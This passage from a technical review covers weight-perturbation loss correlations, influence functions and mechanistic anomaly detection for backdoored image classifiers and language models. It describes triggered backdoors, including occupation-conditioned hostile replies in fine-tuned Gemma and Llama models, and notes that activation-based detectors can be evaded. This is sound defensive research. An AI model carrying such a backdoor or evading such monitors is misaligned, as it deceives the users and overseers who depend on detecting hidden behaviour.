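Close to w*, the covariance is approximately a weighted gradient inner product. Write δ = w − w*. If w* is a minimum, the exponent in p(w) is approximately a constant minus ½ δᵀ(βH + γI)δ, so δ follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹. To first order, the loss on x changes by g_x · δ and the loss on z by g_z · δ. Therefore

Cov(ℓ_x, ℓ_z) ≈ g_xᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_z = Σ_j (ξ_j · g_x)(ξ_j · g_z) / (βλ_j + γ),

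where ξ_j is the j-th eigenvector of H and λ_j its eigenvalue. With β = 1, this is the damped influence function with its sign reversed. Directions that the data leave free count most, with a weight of 1/γ. If γ is much larger than every βλ_j, all the weights are nearly equal and the covariance reduces to the plain gradient inner product divided by γ.

In the toy model with β = 1 and γ = 0.1, suppose a reference example has the loss gradient (1, 0) and an OOD input has (1, 5). Their losses have a covariance of about 0.1. A normal input with gradient (1, 0) would have the same covariance with the reference example, so raw covariance does not distinguish the OOD input from the normal one. But the OOD input's loss has a variance of about 250, because it depends on the free weight w₂. Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation with the reference example of 0.02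 for the OOD input and 1 for the normal one. The unweighted cosine between the OOD and reference gradients is 0.20, so weighting by curvature makes them look less alike.

The first-order formula leaves out part of the covariance. If the model fits two inputs well, both loss gradients, and therefore their inner product, may be close to zero. But both losses might still rise by ½δ₁² when the first weight moves by δ₁ in either direction. They would then rise and fall together, which a covariance computed from perturbed weights would detect.

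### Drawing the weights

No formula gives the covariance exactly for a deep network, so Kreer and colleagues estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This sampler resembles ordinary training with two additions, a pull toward the trained weights and random noise. One update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) [ (nβ/m) Σ_{k in batch} ∇ℓ_k(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε ξ_t,

where ε is now the step size, n is the number of training examples, m is the batch size, and ξ_t is a vector of standard normal noise. The procedure runs as follows:

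1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Pick a random batch of m training examples, compute their loss gradients, and multiply the sum by n/m to estimate the gradient for the whole training set.
3. Take a small step that lowers the training loss and moves the weights back toward w*.
4. Add noise to every weight.
5. Run the network with the new weights on every input of interest and record each loss.
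6. Repeat from step 2, usually in several independent chains. Discard the first draws of each chain if they depend too much on the starting point.

The losses recorded for one input form its loss trace, and the covariance between two traces estimates the covariance between the two losses.

For a single weight, let w* = 0, βL(w) = 2w² and γ = 1, with a step size of 0.1. At w = 0.2, the training loss contributes 0.8 to the gradient and the pull toward w* contributes 0.2. Multiplying their sum by half the step size gives 0.05, so the weight moves down to 0.15 before noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 is added. Over many small steps, the noise balances the two restoring forces, and the weight's distribution settles to a normal with variance 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2, as the first-order formula predicts.

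To test whether these covariances predict real influence, Kreer and colleagues retrained a network of about two million weights 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the predicted and actual losses on the test images. The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, and both consistently did better than the plain gradient inner product. This is evidence that weighting by curvature adds information, although all the scores varied substantially between repetitions.

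### The loss kernel

Influence functions relate a training example to a query. Adam and colleagues drop the minus sign and apply the same covariance to any two inputs, whether or not the model trained on them. Their loss kernel and its normalised form are

K(x, z) = Cov[ℓ(x; w), ℓ(z; w)]

R(x, z) = K(x, z) / √(K(x, x) K(z, z)).

R is the correlation between the two losses and lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't change if one loss is rescaled or shifted by a constant. Here are three inputs with only four draws of the weights:

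| Input | Loss trace | Mean | Deviations from the mean | R with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | 1 |
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 | 0 |

The products of A's deviations and the reference's add up to 0.10. The squared deviations add up to 0.05 for the reference and 0.20 for A, so R = 0.10/√(0.05 × 0.20) = 1. For B, the products are −0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03, which add up to 0, so R = 0. B's average loss is much closer than A's to the reference's, so a detector comparing average losses would wrongly choose B as the more similar input.

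Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between losses on two tasks is zero when a model handles the tasks with separate sets of weights. Suppose the losses on task A depend only on the weights w_A, and those on task B only on w_B. The training loss is then a sum L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), and the distance from w* splits in the same way. The density p(w) is therefore a product of one factor for w_A and one for w_B, so w_A and w_B are independent, and the losses that depend on them have zero covariance.

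This is the main theoretical reason to expect the kernel to help with anomaly detection. An input that activates a hidden mechanism, separate from those used for normal inputs, should show little correlation with normal inputs. Adam and colleagues caution that real networks may not keep mechanisms in separate weights, since the same neurons often serve several purposes. A correlation of zero also does not prove that two mechanisms are separate. In the table, B's loss is exactly 0.05 + 20(r − 0.25)², where r is the reference's loss, so the reference's loss completely determines B's even though their correlation is zero.

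### Tests on arithmetic and ImageNet

Adam and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, where results wrap around to stay between 0 and 96. They used different symbols for the numbers in each task to encourage the model to develop separate mechanisms. Once the model answered perfectly, they computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half from each task.

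A map that places strongly correlated problems close together showed one cluster for addition and one for division. A small third cluster contained the division problems with a dividend of zero, whose answer is always zero. Covariances were close to zero between tasks and much larger within a task.

A single axis also separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931. That axis came from how much each problem's average loss rose under perturbation, so the figure doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the pairwise covariances. The two tasks used separate symbols and so had no input embeddings in common, which made the test easier. The model had learned both tasks, so neither was out-of-distribution.

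The larger experiment used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and 10,000 validation images. Strongly correlated images tended to share a texture, shape, colour or subject. To measure this, Adam and colleagues compared the kernel with WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns in which terriers fall under dogs and dogs under mammals. They took the 30 images most correlated with each image, excluding any with the same label. These neighbours shared WordNet categories more often than expected by chance, and the effect was strongest for images with very specific labels. On the map, animals lay apart from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, primates and birds each had their own region. The same computation on an untrained network produced almost no such structure.

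Excluding images with the same label was necessary because noise in the final-layer weights can raise or lower the losses of all images with a given label at once. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly even on an untrained network by running the sampler for ten steps. This artefact is a harder problem for a detector that uses the predicted class as a new input's label. If the classifier calls an unfamiliar image a truck, the image's loss may correlate with those of real trucks only because they share the label.

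In another test, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images the wrong labels and trained Inception-v1 to convergence. The model could fit these images only by memorising them, which requires precise weights, so small perturbations should change their loss more. The variance of the loss, K(z, z), averaged 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the rest, and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958. This is the closest they come to testing anomaly detection, but the mislabelled images were part of the training data, and the score used only each image's own variance, without comparing it with known examples. They mention OOD detection as a possible application but did not test it. Keenan and colleagues later built a detector on these covariances.

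### Local ensembles

An earlier method, introduced in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019), did use free directions in weight space to detect unfamiliar inputs. It treats a prediction as unreliable if the training data don't determine it. A standard way to find such predictions is to train many networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. Local ensembles imitate this with one trained network by estimating how much its prediction would change if the weights moved in directions that leave the training loss nearly constant.

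Sort the eigenvectors of H by the size of their eigenvalues, and treat all but the first m as flat. Let U_m be the matrix whose columns are the flat directions, and let g(x) be the gradient of the prediction. The score is

E_m(x) = ‖U_mᵀ g(x)‖,

the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the flat directions. If the weights move at random within those directions, with the same variance in each, then to first order the standard deviation of the prediction is proportional to E_m(x). A high score therefore indicates an unreliable prediction.

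In the toy model, w₂ is the only flat direction. The training input (1, 0) has the gradient (1, 0) and a score of 0, while the OOD input (1, 5) has the gradient (1, 5) and a score of 5. The classical influence function fails here because H has a zero eigenvalue. Madras and colleagues point out that this eigenvalue is useful because it shows which predictions the data do not determine.

The local ensemble score is more like the variance K(x, x) than the covariance of two inputs. To first order, K(x, x) weights each squared gradient component by 1/(βλ_j + γ), whereas the local ensemble score gives flat directions a weight of 1 and all others 0. The training set affects the score only by determining which directions are flat, and the score doesn't compare an input with individual reference examples.

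On four small tabular datasets, Madras and colleagues compared the score with the spread of predictions across 20 separately trained networks and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.87. In a second test, they added columns that were always a fixed mixture of two others during training, then broke that relationship in some of the test rows. Local ensembles detected the altered rows better than nearest-neighbour distances between either inputs or activations.

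Results on images were less consistent. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities, choosing the training images so that the label always matched an unrelated attribute. For example, every man wore glasses and no woman did. The OOD test images broke this pattern. Error rates were at most 6% on images that followed the pattern and at least 90% on those that broke it, so the classifiers had evidently learned the wrong attribute. The AUROCs for detecting the second kind were:

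| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Nearest neighbour, final layer | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.480 | 0.497 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

The loss-gradient version computes a score for each possible label and takes the smallest. It beat softmax confidence by only 0.03 and 0.01 on the first two tasks, and was worse than chance on the last two. The prediction-gradient version did better on the last two but failed badly on the first task, so a user would need to know in advance which version to choose.

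The results may be weak partly because small perturbations reach only one kind of solution. A network that relies on glasses will probably still rely on them after a small change of weights, so all its perturbed copies will make the same mistake. A separately trained network might have learned something else. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method doesn't fully replace an ensemble. The loss kernel has the same limitation because it also samples only near w*.

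The choice of m also matters. If m is too small, the supposedly flat directions include some that the data constrain, and familiar inputs receive high scores, whereas too large an m makes the score miss some directions that the data don't constrain. The celebrity classifiers had 1.37 million weights, but Madras and colleagues removed only 3,000 directions because storing more eigenvectors takes too much memory. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) applies the same score to quantum models and also reports that the score's success depends heavily on m.

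### Cost and sampler settings

Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs. The sampler ran 15 chains with 500 recorded draws each, so every image went through the network 7,500 times. A detector could save the sampled weights and reuse them, because they don't depend on the new input. Each new input would still need one pass for every saved set of weights, while softmax confidence needs only one pass in total.

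Sampling can be faster or slower than other ways of computing influence, depending on the size of the model and the number of queries. Kreer and colleagues found EK-FAC about five times faster than sampling on the small CIFAR-10 network. For the largest language models they tested, with up to 2.8 billion weights, sampling was about a hundred times faster. That comparison used only 400 training texts and 18 queries. EK-FAC spends much of its time on a one-time preparatory step, so more queries would reduce the gap.

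The sampler's settings affect both what the kernel measures and how precisely it is estimated. With γ = 100, Adam and colleagues found that highly correlated ImageNet images tended to share colours. As they raised γ to 1,300, the correlations depended less on colour and more on WordNet category. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, but this range may not suit other networks. If γ is too low, a detector might flag unusual colours but miss unusual objects.

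There is no established way to choose β, γ and the step size. For the CIFAR-10 network, Kreer and colleagues obtained stable results over a wide range of settings, provided the loss traces converged. Language models were more difficult. When they fine-tuned a model with 14 million weights on subsets of Wikipedia text, the correlation between predicted and actual losses averaged 0.110 for the Bayesian influence function, even after a wide search for good settings. It averaged 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient inner product. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but the Bayesian influence function showed no advantage over the simpler gradient inner product.

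Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identify a more basic problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. In a language model with a billion weights, SGLD with standard localisation moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the losses came from networks that no longer behaved like the trained one. When localisation was strong enough to prevent this, the draws followed the prior and the training loss had almost no effect on them. By the first-order formula, covariances from such draws would be little more than gradient inner products.

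Ji and colleagues instead perturbed one component at a time, such as a single attention head, and kept only the draws that preserved the model's predictions. For small perturbations of this kind, a quadratic approximation matched the average loss to within 0.04%. Draws that change the model's behaviour therefore seem to be the main source of what a sampler records beyond curvature. They tested only one model, on a bracket-matching task, and measured average losses, not covariances between inputs.

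## Detecting anomalies by attribution to trusted examples

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look right. For example, a detector should flag the label "airplane" if a backdoored classifier gives it because of a checkerboard patch rather than wings. One way to look for such a process is to examine loss correlations with trusted examples.

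### Normal and abnormal reasons

Paul Christiano set out the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It starts with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict the same images, which appear to show the diamond in place, either because nobody will touch it or because a robber will replace it with a fake between two frames. Given many cases in which the diamond really stayed in place, a detector should determine whether a new prediction arises for the same reason.

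Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let D be a dataset on which f varies for normal reasons. For a new input x*, the detector estimates how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] those reasons explain. This differs from OOD detection because a model can process an unfamiliar input normally or an ordinary-looking input abnormally.

ARC's proposed test allows for some bad cases in D. Suppose that tampering accounts for at most a fraction ε of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of those cases might then be the full set of good reasons. The detector flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain the prediction. With ε = 1%, a set could leave out a reason that accounts for 0.5% of cases, so the detector would flag any input that only this reason explains, whether the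 reason was tampering or a rare but harmless circumstance.

A more serious kind of false alarm occurs when the model does something new that the user wants. If D contains no robbery attempts and the model finds a clever way to stop a robber, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in D, so the detector may treat the defence like tampering. ARC suggests using more than one sensor to distinguish a defence from tampering. A successful defence affects both the camera and a pressure plate by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a robber has to tamper with each sensor separately.

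ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation", so this was a research plan, not a working detector. ARC recommended backdoors as a test case because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms, and researchers know which inputs activate which. The detector receives the triggered input and only has to recognise it, which ARC expected to be far easier than finding out whether a model contains a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) suggests using the resulting signal to filter out anomalous cases or investigate them more closely.

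### Influence functions and nearest neighbours

An earlier detector of adversarial images already relied on attribution to known examples. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, reasoned that the training examples that support a prediction should also be the ones that resemble the input in feature space. An adversarial change may break this link. For each input, their method works as follows:

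1. Use the classical influence function to estimate how each training example affects the loss on the input's predicted label.
2. Select the M most helpful examples, which lower that loss the most, and the M most harmful ones, which raise it the most.
3. Measure the distance from the input's features to those of each selected example, and the example's rank among all the input's neighbours.
4. Pass the distances and ranks to a logistic regression trained on normal images and adversarial versions of them.

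The most helpful examples for a normal truck might all be among its hundred nearest neighbours, while those for an adversarial truck that the model classifies as a bird might rank in the thousands.

On CIFAR-10, the detector scored AUROCs of 0.951 to 1.000 against six attacks. It did worse on CIFAR-100, with AUROCs of 0.749 and 0.772 against two of the attacks. Cohen and colleagues excluded every image that the network misclassified before the attack, and these may be the normal images hardest to distinguish from adversarial ones. They also trained each detector on the same attack they tested it on. When they trained it on the simplest attack and used only the last layer's features, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.870 to 0.990 for the other five. In a separate test, an attack designed with the detector in mind lowered its accuracy only from 91.95% to 90.81%, but a single attack is weak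 evidence that the detector is robust.

Almost all the useful information came from the distance to the most helpful examples. Against one attack, this distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.998, the same as all four kinds of measurement together. The influence function is therefore mainly a way to choose the reference examples, and the comparison uses activations. Choosing them is slow, because each new input requires an influence estimate for every training example. To save time, Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when testing.

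### Correlating losses with a trusted set

Keenan and colleagues use the influence estimate itself as the measure of similarity. Their detector needs a differentiable model and a set of trusted examples, but not the original training data or any examples of the anomaly. They call the approach functional attribution because it measures how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input.

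The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the trusted data into a sampling set, which guides the weight perturbations, and a reference set R for comparison.
2. Run the unperturbed model on every reference example and test input, and record the label ŷ that it predicts.
3. Perturb the weights many times with the Langevin sampler, keeping the loss on the sampling set low.
4. After each perturbation, compute the loss ℓ(x, ŷ; w) for every input, always using its original predicted label. This gives each input a loss trace.
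5. Compute the correlation between the test input's trace and the trace of each reference example.
6. Combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is too low.

As a formula, the score is

score(x) = Agg over z in R of Corr[ℓ(z, ŷ_z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ_x; w)].

Using the predicted label focuses the comparison on the model's actual output. When the model classifies an image of a truck stamped with a checkerboard as an airplane, the loss on "airplane" rises if a perturbation weakens the model's response to the checkerboard. The loss on "truck" would measure how close the model is to the correct answer, which does little to explain why it gave the wrong one.

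Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary more under perturbation, and this extra variance can dominate the raw covariance. They average over all reference examples by default, and the alternative for image classifiers is to use the largest class average.

A shared predicted label also produces some correlation, which raises the scores of both a real airplane and a stamped truck that the model classifies as an airplane. To tell them apart, the anomaly detector has to rely on any further correlation among real airplanes, for example because they activate the same wing detector in the model.

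### Concordance

Correlation ignores differences in the size and spread of two loss traces. Keenan and colleagues therefore also try the concordance correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the values themselves agree:

CCC = 2σ₁₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two traces, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance.

The traces (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) from the loss-kernel example have a correlation of 1. Their means are 0.25 and 0.5, their variances (dividing by 4) are 0.0125 and 0.05, and their covariance is 0.025. The concordance is

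2 × 0.025 / (0.0125 + 0.05 + 0.0625) = 0.4.

If the second trace had the same spread but a mean of 0.25, the concordance would be 0.8. The difference in means accounts for the rest of the reduction.

This stricter measure may help because the losses of triggered images tend to have higher means and variances. Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoor mechanisms are more fragile than the features used for natural images, so perturbing the weights disrupts them more easily. But if so, a low concordance may reflect a fragile prediction instead of an unusual mechanism. The mislabelled images that Adam and colleagues studied also had unusually variable losses, and a normal but difficult photograph might receive a low concordance for the same reason.

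### Comparing test inputs with one another

The detector can score each input as it arrives, which Keenan and colleagues call online detection. If a whole batch is available, an offline version also uses correlations between test inputs:

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of inputs, trusted or untrusted, and use 1 minus the correlation as a distance.
2. Set the distance to infinity for any pair with the same predicted label, to remove the effect of sharing a label.
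3. Use UMAP, an algorithm that places inputs with small distances close together, to arrange all the inputs on a map.
4. Score each test input by its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues attribute the offline version's advantage partly to a mechanism that triggered inputs share, which makes their losses correlate so that the inputs form a cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the second step, which discards direct correlations between images with the same predicted label. All the image attacks in their tests aim at the same target label, so successfully triggered images lose their direct correlations with one another. These images could still end up together on the map because they have similar correlations with images of other classes.

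### Why anomalies might lie in flat directions

In the theory behind the detector, a direction in weight space is sharp if the trusted loss rises steeply along it and flat if the loss hardly changes. An attacker who wants a backdoor to go unnoticed must preserve the model's accuracy on normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor must therefore rely mostly on flat directions, since using sharp ones would damage normal predictions.

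In the first-order formula for the covariance of two losses, direction i has the weight

s_i = 1 / (βλ_i + γ),

where λ_i is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. If the gradients of normal inputs lay entirely in sharp directions and those of anomalous inputs entirely in flat ones, the covariance between the two kinds would be zero.

Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for partial overlap. Let m_i(z) be the share of the squared length of z's gradient that lies in direction i. These shares add up to 1. Define

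S(z) = Σ_i s_i m_i(z)

B(z, z′) = Σ_i s_i √(m_i(z) m_i(z′)).

S is an input's self-energy, which is large if its gradient lies mostly in flat directions. B is the overlap between two inputs. If the two gradients have the same sign in every direction, their losses have the correlation

ρ(z, z′) = B(z, z′) / √(S(z) S(z′)).

Write T for a trusted example, c for a clean test input and a for an anomalous one. Detection succeeds if ρ(T, c) > ρ(T, a). Cancelling S(T), squaring and rearranging gives

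R²A > 1, with R = B(T, c) / B(T, a) and A = S(a) / S(c).

R is the overlap ratio, and A is the self-energy amplification.

For example, suppose there is one sharp direction with weight 1 and one flat direction with weight 4. The trusted and clean gradients have 90% of their squared length in the sharp direction, while the anomalous gradient has 90% in the flat one. Then

- B(T, c) = 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 and B(T, a) = 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.5, so R = 0.87.
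- S(c) = 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 and S(a) = 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7, so A = 2.85.

The product R²A is 2.14, so detection succeeds even though the anomalous input overlaps more with the trusted example than the clean input does. The anomalous input's high variance reduces its correlation to 0.68, compared with 1 for the clean input.

Keenan and colleagues tested these ideas on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on shrunken MNIST digits, then installed a backdoor by continuing training with a noise pattern blended into some images. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient length for clean images, while it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for triggered images. The weight change that installed the backdoor also lay more in flat directions than the clean weights did. These results support the predicted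 difference, though 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13%.

For this network, R²A was 1.15 ± 0.02. Since R²A is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, the formula predicts that clean images correlate with trusted examples only about 7% more strongly than triggered ones do. The real gap may be larger, because the formula assumes that gradients agree in sign everywhere, while the measured agreement with trusted gradients was consistently higher for clean images. If the gap is larger, the detector depends at least partly on which way the gradients point, and not only on how much of their length lies in flat directions.

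The derivation also assumes a regular model, whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks violate this assumption, and Keenan and colleagues present the result as geometric intuition. Adding γ makes the matrix invertible, but it doesn't make a quadratic approximation of the loss accurate in flat directions, where the backdoor is supposed to lie. The second-order term vanishes in those directions, so higher-order terms can matter most.

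Studies of curvature give some indirect evidence. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that the training loss curves more sharply in backdoored models than in benign ones. This need not contradict the theory, because the training loss includes triggered images, and a direction can be flat for clean images but steep for triggered ones. The increase also may not be general. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) finds that in logistic regression on digits, a backdoor barely changes the curvature with respect to the weights, though it greatly increases the curvature with respect to the input.

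*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, examines the loss surface separately for clean and triggered images. Most of its backdoored CIFAR-10 models have fairly flat surfaces for clean images, but the surface for triggered images depends on the attack. With several attacks that apply the same trigger to every image, it is even flatter than for clean images. It can be very sharp when the trigger varies from image to image. Triggered inputs are therefore not always fragile, which counts against the suggested reason why concordance helps. None of these studies measures how the gradients of triggered images are distributed over the flat and sharp directions of the trusted loss, which is what the theory is about.

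### Results on image backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on ready-made image classifiers from *BackdoorBench*, covering seven attacks and four datasets. They excluded some combinations because of problems with the published data, leaving 25. In the main test, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images. They compared the detector with seven defences, five of which repair the model or its training and two of which screen inputs.

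The defence effectiveness rating (DER) puts both types of defence on one scale:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR is the drop in the attack's success rate, and ΔACC is the drop in accuracy on clean images. A defence that cuts attack success from 98% to 3% and accuracy from 93% to 90% has a rating of (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. A defence that does nothing has a rating of 0.5. If a defence screens inputs, each clean image it rejects counts as an error.

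The table gives average ratings. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

| Dataset | Best of the seven defences | Mean correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
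| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best online version had an overall rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, a defence that blends each input with clean images and checks how much the prediction changes. STRIP had the highest average of the seven defences, but others did better on three of the four datasets. Concordance had a smaller advantage over the best defence on each dataset, between 0.007 and 0.051. Its main strength was consistency, whereas one of the other defences had ratings from 0.12 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 alone, depending on the attack.

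The choice of aggregation also mattered. Against one attack on traffic signs, mean correlation had a rating of 0.996 and best-class correlation 0.704. Against another attack on Tiny ImageNet, both had a rating of 0.500, no better than doing nothing, while concordance reached 0.765 and the offline version 0.998. A user who doesn't know the attack can't choose the best version in advance.

The ratings are probably optimistic for two reasons. First, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised each detector's rating, which requires knowing which test images carry the trigger. They did the same for the two other input-screening defences, but took the results of the five remaining defences from a public leaderboard that used default settings. Second, nearly half of the test images carried the trigger. An offline detector in real use might see only a few triggered inputs in a large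 batch, so comparing them might help less.

With 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the best online version had a rating of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest of the other defences and 0.70 for the offline version. A rating this low could mean that the detector missed triggered images, or that the backdoor was too weak for a defence to gain much by stopping it. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, for example, even a perfect defence has a rating of 0.65.

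Other methods for repairing backdoored models have reported ratings at least as high, but in different tests. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an average of 0.971 over eight attacks, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports 0.981 on Tiny ImageNet. Keenan and colleagues did not include either method, so their results don't show that the detector is better than every available defence.

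### Results on language models

To test the detector on text, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed hostile reply under a certain condition. In the simple version, the condition was a tag in the prompt. In a harder version, the prompt included a short biography, and the condition was that the person was a software engineer. They averaged the loss over the words the model generated for each prompt, and scored the prompt by its mean correlation with 313 trusted prompts.

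They compared the detector with four methods that use activations. The table gives AUROCs for two of them. TED measures how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.987 |
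| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, occupation | 16,384 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Loss correlation had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. Its advantage was small when the trigger was a tag and the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, but large when the model had to infer the person's occupation. An adversary can also evade detectors that rely on activations, which is another reason to want a signal that doesn't use them.

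These AUROCs cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. After 1,024 examples, for instance, Llama gave the hostile reply to 48% of the triggered prompts, and the AUROC excludes the rest.

A larger limitation is that every triggered prompt in the test produced the same short reply, while normal prompts produced varied and helpful answers. The detector's losses depend directly on the wording of the replies, so it may have separated the two groups by their outputs, which a simple text filter could also do. The tests therefore show that the detector recognises the backdoored behaviour, but not that it can detect when an unusual process has produced an ordinary answer.

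### Different mechanisms with the same output

A better test of the original idea uses "quirky" language models, which the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2023. These models answer accurately when a prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule when it names Bob. In the arithmetic version, the model judges whether a sum is true. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. The possible answers are "True" and "False" for both names.

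Keenan and colleagues put only Alice's examples in the trusted set. The offline detector separated Bob's examples from new examples of Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. On the map, the examples grouped first by answer and then by name within each answer. A detector could not have identified the mechanism from the output here. However, the name appears in the prompt, so some of the separation could come from how the model processes that word rather than from the rule it applies. The test problems were also no harder than those used in training.

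EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of its mechanistic methods consistently outperformed baselines that used only activations. It also reports that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring one input at a time, which fits the offline detector's higher ratings on image backdoors.

Loss correlations can also distinguish several kinds of anomaly in the same model. Keenan and colleagues gave a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier clean images, triggered images, adversarial images and house numbers from SVHN. A map of the loss correlations grouped the images mainly by class, with separate subgroups for each kind of input, and placed the house numbers far from the rest. This evidence is only visual, and the detector's scores on OpenOOD are less clear-cut.

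When tested on adversarial inputs to a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the offline detector had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.972 against two strong attacks that refine an image over many steps, but only 0.880 against a simple one-step attack. Cohen and colleagues' detector reached almost 1.000 against the one-step attack, after training on examples of it. The two tests used different networks and may have used attacks of different strengths, so the gap doesn't show which detector is better.

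## Turning a score into an alarm

A similarity score ranks inputs from abnormal to normal. To decide which ones to flag, the user also needs a set of known examples, a threshold, an idea of how common anomalies are, and enough computing power to score every input.

### How many trusted examples

Reference sets can be small. Keenan and colleagues tested their loss-correlation detector on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, using 50 to 2,500 trusted images. With only 50, five per class, the detector had an AUROC of 0.988 when it used the largest class average. Larger sets helped, but the gains diminished beyond 250 images.

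The sampling set that guides the weight perturbations is separate from these 50 images and contained 2,500 images in the main backdoor experiments. The classifier had not trained on any image in either set.

Another way to keep the reference set small is to select typical examples. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) compares an input's activations with those of correctly classified training images from the predicted class, keeping only the 10% of examples from the densest regions. This saves memory and removes outliers, but it may remove rare examples that the model handles normally.

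### Anomalies in the trusted set

The user has to trust both the model's answers on the reference examples and the process that produced them. Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when some trusted images carry a backdoor trigger. The table gives AUROCs for three versions of their detector.

| Trusted set | Mean correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
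| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger as the test images | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

If some trusted images carry the same trigger as a test image, their losses rise and fall with the test image's, which raises the test image's score.

Best-class correlation probably degrades most because the triggered images are concentrated in one class. If 125 of 2,500 trusted images carry the trigger, they make up only 5% of the overall mean. But if the detector groups images by predicted label, nearly all 125 fall in the attacker's target class, where they make up about a third of the average.

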